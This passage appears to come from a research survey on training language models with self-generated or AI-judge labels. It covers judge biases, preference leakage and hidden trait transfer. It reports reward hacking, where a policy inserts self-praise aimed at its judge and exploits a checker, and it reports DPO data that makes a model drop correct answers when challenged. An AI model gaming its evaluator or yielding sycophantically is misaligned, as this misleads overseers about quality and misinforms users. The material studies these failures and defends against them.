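Part of the reason may be that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes", and the training method doesn't rescale it. If the judge has become so lenient that this probability is always between 95% and 99%, the rewards differ by at most 0.04. But if the judge is given the true answer and assigns a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being right, that solution's reward is 6.9 lower than a correct one's. A few problems with known answers could therefore have a large effect on training. DPO uses only the order of two scores, so the same share of known answers might help it less.

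### When checking is easier than solving

Self-labelling is also safer when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To reach 29 from 3, 7 and 8, the player has to find 3 × 7 + 8, but checking that solution takes only one line of arithmetic.

Two small Qwen3 base models wrote solutions to 4,000 puzzles and used a separate prompt to judge whether each solution was correct. Using these self-verification verdicts as the reward worked much better than using the average log-probability of the tokens. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker, but their accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising.

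The 1.7B base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts. An instruction-trained version of the same model worked with both and improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. He et al. conclude that a model must follow instructions well for self-verification to succeed.

A program could check these puzzles perfectly, so the experiment tests the principle rather than meeting a practical need. For specialist terms, checking is easy if there is a glossary, because the model only has to look for the required term. Without a glossary, a model that hasn't learned the right term may be no better at checking a translation than at writing it.

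### Warning signs

The model's own reward can't reveal a collapse, because it rises in both successful and failing runs. Other measurements are more useful, but the most direct ones need an oracle.

| Signal | Warning sign | Needs an oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (how widely the next-token probabilities are spread) | An unusually fast fall | No |
| Answer length | Steady growth or shrinkage | No |
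| Repeated phrases | The same wording in unrelated answers | No |
| Self-reward fidelity | A low starting value or a fall | Yes |
| Reward accuracy | Rewards match true answers less often | Yes |

Monitoring entropy takes little compute, but interpreting it is difficult. In He and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell faster when models trained on majority-vote labels than on true answers, even while both produced similar gains. Base models that collapsed sooner than their further-trained versions had started with higher entropy, so high entropy doesn't mean that a model is safe.

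Changes in length are also ambiguous, because a policy may have learned to give more complete answers. Repeated phrases are a more specific sign of trouble. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they spread in a related setting, with a fixed reward model trained on human preferences. In a counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing task, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". The reward model's scores kept rising in both tasks while scores on outside benchmarks fell.

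Baldo and colleagues had a language model read a sample of answers every five training steps and write penalties for suspicious patterns. This let training run longer and raised the final benchmark scores. A self-labelling team could monitor its model's answers the same way, but this check would miss a false definition that the model repeats in varied wording.

Low self-reward fidelity can reveal a problem before answer quality falls. In some of Zhu and colleagues' runs, answer quality rose in the first round and fell later, but fidelity was low from the start. With only 32 trusted labels, their estimates of fidelity averaged 90.5% for a healthy run and 73.3% for a damaged one, close to the full measurements of 91.1% and 74.4%.

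Detecting smaller differences in fidelity requires many more labels. With simple random sampling, an estimate near 80% from 256 labels has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish 81% fidelity from 76%. In the main experiment, that difference separated a slight gain from a six-point loss. Fidelity can also stay fairly high when answer quality stops improving. With CREAM on high-disagreement general-knowledge prompts, Qwen3-4B ended with 87.7% fidelity but slightly lower answer quality than before training.

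He et al. compare models before a long training run by measuring the Model Collapse Step, the point in a short self-labelled run at which reward accuracy (the share of rewards that match the truth) falls below 1%. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted larger gains from training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Calculating reward accuracy requires true answers, although the paper says the test needs none. The 1% threshold also comes far too late to serve as an alarm during training, so a team would need to act when reward accuracy first starts to fall.

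## What else does a labelling model pass on?

Even a stable self-labelling loop can teach the policy habits that its developers didn't choose. A preference label records which answer is better but not why. If a judge tends to rate long answers higher, DPO makes long answers more probable as well as good ones. Some of these side effects are easy to see in the policy's answers, but others have no visible sign in the training data.

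### Length

Judge models differ in whether they favour padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same answers, using a measure on which positive values mean that the judge favours the longer one. Gemini Pro, Flash and Llama scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

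Even a mild bias adds up over a dataset. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. If a judge with this bias labelled 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, it would choose the longer answer 5,370 times and the shorter one 4,630 times, a difference of 740. Random errors would typically produce a difference of only about 100. The policy can learn to favour length because length is a property of the text it writes. In the next round, its answers are longer and the judge again favours the longest. This may have contributed to the growth in answer length in the first self-rewarding experiment.

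The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval makes the score fairer but leaves the policy just as wordy. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the correction, which fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and removes the part due to length. To change the policy, a team has to correct the loss or the labels, for example with the length penalty in DICE. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) changes the labels by scoring answers on logical entailment (whether one text follows from another) and a separate verifier's verdict.

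Correcting a length bias can also make a model less accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. One 8B model from AllenAI was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose, so it favoured short answers. A correction raised its accuracy on verbose solutions to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. A DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, with 49.5% on concise solutions and 83.7% on verbose ones. The same correction lowered both figures to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. A team should therefore measure the direction of its judge's bias before correcting it, and check accuracy again afterwards.

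### The order of the answers

Many judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 908 pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 of its 908 pairs and whichever came first on one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reversing the order changed one 7B reward model's score on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points.

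Position bias does lasting harm when the order of the answers is linked to something the policy can learn. The policy can't learn position itself, because it writes one answer at a time. Suppose a judge picks the second answer regardless of quality on 30% of pairs and is right on the rest. If the order is random, half of those 30% are right by luck, so 85% of the labels are correct and the errors tend to cancel out. But if a pipeline always puts the old model's answer first and the new model's second, the judge picks the new model's answer in all of those 30%. The policy then learns whatever distinguishes the new model's answers, including their faults.

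Randomizing the order of the two answers is the remedy that needs the least compute. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements but also identifies the unreliable labels, so in this example the pipeline could discard the 30% and keep 70% that are all correct. The bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, so the discarded pairs will often be the hard ones. That survey also describes training judges with a reward for giving the same verdict in both orders.

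The order of the criteria in a marking scheme can also affect a judge's choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging them changed which answer came top in 21–38% of cases, even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by one measure. Shuffling the criteria helps here as well.

These remedies don't remove a bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on the same samples of model behaviour. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with text length, while the human ratings correlated at 0.44. The judges also tended to agree with what a model had reported about itself, and the human raters did not. Agreement between judges would therefore have made their ratings look more reliable than they were.

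### A preference for one's own answers

A model that chooses its own answer may be biased, or the answer may simply be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by using only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of bias is

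bias = (how often it picks its own answer in both orders) − (how often it picks a given answer in both orders when other models wrote both)

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest bias towards its own answers, at 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points.

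The subtraction does not fully isolate self-preference. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them will often choose its own answers, even if it doesn't recognise them, and the comparison with other models' answers won't remove this effect. The size of self-preference is also disputed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

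In a self-rewarding loop, the same policy usually writes both answers, so a simple preference for its own work doesn't favour either one. This bias matters more when a pipeline compares the policy's draft with someone else's correction. A self-favouring judge might mark the policy's "solicitud de extracción" as chosen and the translator's "pull request" as rejected, and DPO would then train the policy away from the correct term. If the translator is trusted, the pipeline can avoid this by always marking the correction as chosen.

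Some researchers think self-preference may also come from familiarity, with judges favouring text they would have been likely to write. If so, a judge choosing between two of the policy's own answers could favour the more typical one. Training on such labels would make typical answers more common still, much like sharpening.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by asking the judge to compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and using the majority verdict as the label. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average in the models where it was strong. Another option is to use a judge from a different model family, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

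### Praise written for the judge

A policy can also learn to influence its judge directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a policy to predict how software would respond to a command, and a judge scored each prediction on five qualities. During reinforcement learning, the policy began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. These additions raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

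Here, the habit and the judge's error develop together. If one of eight sampled answers happens to include self-praise and gets a higher score, training makes such praise more common. In Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiment, this kind of habit led to collapse.

The Qwen developers took three measures against self-praise. They had programs check some of the predictions, and combined these checks with the judge's scores in the reward at a ratio of 1 to 9. They instructed the judge to require an exact match wherever the software's response was predictable, so that praise earned nothing in those cases. They also removed the model's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge. The first two measures need a known correct response, which many open-ended questions don't have. Removing the reasoning is possible for any task, but the model can still put praise in the answer itself.

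### Preference leakage

Preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on a relative's data, can also distort the evaluation of the finished model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the judge and the data generator can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs.
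- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models also judged the students against one another. If a student's win rate is a with its own teacher as judge and b with the other student's teacher, the leakage score is

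(a − b) / (a + b)

averaged over the two students. If both students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins 61.8% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the other teacher does. The table gives scores for Mistral 7B students whose data came from GPT-4o and Gemini, or from models trained on their outputs.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
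|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two teachers, the leakage score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for larger Qwen students. The score was also much smaller when the teachers supplied only preference labels, which contain much less of a teacher's style than full answers do. When Li and colleagues trained Mistral on human-written answers and then used DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, the score was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4% for two equally good students.

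Leakage makes self-labelled systems look better than they are because the same preferences can shape both the training and the evaluation. Suppose a policy learns from its own labels to write long answers with many headings, and a related model with the same preferences judges it. Part of the policy's gain in score will come only from closer agreement with the judge. Gains of two or three points, which are common in this field, are no larger than the inflation Li and colleagues measured for DPO labels. They did not test how leakage changes over several rounds of self-labelling.

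The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so telling a judge not to favor its students is unlikely to work. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Style was one of the clues. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

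Li and colleagues then tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT outputs. Before any remedy, the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured this related model was 17.8 points higher than the rate for the other model. Calibrating GPT-4's scores on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly, to 18.7, although rewriting had worked in the other test. The simplest precaution is to use an unrelated judge for the final evaluation.

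### A love of cats in lists of numbers

All these biases favour something a reader could find in the answers. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model told to love an animal could pass on this preference through lists of numbers it wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) asked whether labels alone could pass on such a preference.

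They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no special instructions, and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge then calculated how probable each continuation was with an instruction to love, for example, cats, and how probable it was with a neutral instruction:

score(y) = log p(y | "You love cats…") − log p(y | neutral instruction)

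A continuation with a log-probability of −40 with the cat instruction and −41 without it has a score of 1, even though it contains only numbers. The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. DPO then trained the student on up to 30,000 such pairs.

Afterwards, Magistrali and colleagues asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. They compared the student with a control model trained on labels from a judge that had only the neutral instruction. They also trained a model with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Any shift in favourite animal that training on number lists causes for unrelated reasons should be similar whichever way round the labels are. The paper doesn't state the unit of the preference shifts in the table.

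| Animal | Shift with original labels | Shift with swapped labels | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, training on the original labels and training on the swapped labels moved the preference in opposite directions, which is strong evidence that the labels carried it. The model trained on the original cat labels was more likely than the control to choose "cat" on 80% of the questions, while the model trained on the swapped labels was more likely to do so on only 2%. The effect was close to zero for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with, but they have no full explanation. The reported margins of error account only for the choice of questions, so a second training run could give somewhat different results.

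The abstract's claim that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds holds for supervised fine-tuning but not for DPO. After a second round of DPO, the total gap fell to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas.

The method also depends on reading the judge's log-probabilities for the whole list. When the researchers instead asked the judge to choose between two lists, the hidden preference did not transfer in the expected direction. For cats, the model trained on the original labels never beat the one trained on the swapped labels. A judge trained to favour the animal gave mixed results. A typical prompted judge is therefore much less likely to pass on hidden traits than this experiment might suggest.

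However, the score has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, which reflects earlier preference training rather than an instruction about cats. If that training also changed the model in an unwanted way, labels based on the implicit reward might pass the change on. Magistrali and colleagues didn't test this.

### Hidden traits in a judge's scores

Subtracting the neutral score removes almost everything except the hidden preference, which makes the preference unusually easy to transmit. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's full log-probability as the reward, without this subtraction. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers and was trained with GRPO, in groups of eight answers per prompt.

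The students were small, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each student's judge was a copy of its base model, given a favourite animal through either an instruction or extra training. Kim and Choi trained students in pairs that differed only in the judge's animal, such as a sloth for one and a lemur for the other. This cancels out changes unrelated to the animal. They ran 48 experiments, one for each combination of two student models, two ways to create the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals.

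The student could not produce enough valid lists in two of the combinations. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in 20 such findings would be expected to be false. The experiments did not establish transfer in the remaining 29, but they don't rule it out.

The effects were small. In Kim and Choi's example, an effect of 0.035 means that the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. The largest established effect was 0.082, a factor of about 1.18. These differences rarely changed what the students wrote when asked about the animals.

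An intervention confirmed that the judge's preference was the cause. For each list, Kim and Choi split the score into the average of the two judges' scores, c, and half the difference between them, s:

reward = c + α · s

With α = 1, this is the student's usual reward. If its own judge scores a list −20 and the other judge scores it −22, then c = −21, s = 1 and the reward is −20. With α = 0, both students get −21. In the two combinations tested, setting α to 0 removed the transfer, although the students changed as much overall as before.

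The preference travelled through small accidents of spelling and number size. The judges slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and numbers of a certain size. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

η · Σ A(y) · k(y)

where η is the learning rate, A(y) is the score of list y relative to its group, and k(y) measures how closely a rise in that list's probability goes with a rise in the preference for the animal. Transfer therefore requires the judge to favour lists that also happen to move this particular student in the right direction.

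This explains why the choice of judge mattered. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations that used a judge from the other model family. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger 8B judges, some from the student's own family. Those judges still had a measurable preference, but it favoured different lists. An unrelated judge may therefore protect against this kind of transfer as well as against preference leakage, although failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none.

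Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, they found an established effect in six of 12 combinations, but in two of those six the effect ran against the judge's preference. The students' implied choices between two descriptions of themselves shifted by at most about one percentage point. Measurements of the judge and student before training correctly predicted no transfer in three combinations and the initial direction of change in the other nine. A team could use such measurements to screen a judge, but only for traits it has thought to test.

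### Ordinary preference data

Hidden traits can pass through real preference data as well as number lists. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that training on a subset of a real preference dataset can give a model a particular preference or persona, even though the individual examples seem unrelated to it. The method picks pairs whose labels slightly favour the trait, so that many weak signals add up. Unlike the effects in Kim and Choi's experiments, these carried over to models with different architectures.

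The researchers in that work selected the data deliberately, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in the normal training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. When the model answered a factual question correctly and was then challenged with a remark such as "Are you sure?", it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

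About half of the DPO pairs were labelled without a judge, by taking Qwen3-32B's answer as chosen and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate of giving in to 35%, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. When the same model always writes the chosen answer, DPO can teach any trait that distinguishes the two models, including traits that are not visible in any single pair.

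The problem was hard to see in the pairs. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn, and the chosen answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, but this didn't reduce the problem. The pairs whose answers GPT-4.1 had picked from a pool of 23 models had less than half the effect of the full dataset. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend using a varied pool of models, or making sure the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic.

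An ordinary self-labelling loop avoids this problem because one policy writes both answers. Temporal self-rewarding might not, since it takes many of its rejected answers from an older version of the policy. If the newer version gives in to users more often, training on these pairs could reinforce that tendency.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden traits in a dataset before training on it. A program searches for an instruction that would change a model's behaviour the way training on the dataset would, then has the model put that instruction into words. On number lists written by a model with a favourite animal, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. The method also identified sycophancy and malicious behaviour in specially selected preference data, usually in at least one of three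 attempts per model. Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets built to contain a trait, so it may not detect an accidental one like OLMo's.

### From small models to large ones

The hidden-trait experiments show that labels and scores can carry a preference that no reader would find in the data. The students had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest current systems, so the results don't establish how common or strong the effect is in large systems. Even among small models, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that only a few traits transfer, and that their transfer depends on the model, the type of data and the training settings. For instance, GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference for sequoias from number lists but not from code.

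Blank and colleagues' result is the most relevant to real systems because it concerns a standard training pipeline and a behaviour that affects users. They found the same pattern in an 8B model when they rebuilt its training data the same way, but they did not test larger student models.

In self-labelling, the judge and the student are the same model, which is one condition that seemed to favour transfer in Kim and Choi's experiments. But the model can pass on only traits it already has, unless its judging prompt or extra training as a judge introduces new ones. The more likely risk is that a weak tendency grows stronger over several rounds. Lecture notes from MIT similarly interpret subliminal effects as amplifying tendencies already present in the model. Magistrali and colleagues found no such growth in a second round of DPO, but there is no comparable test on a large model.
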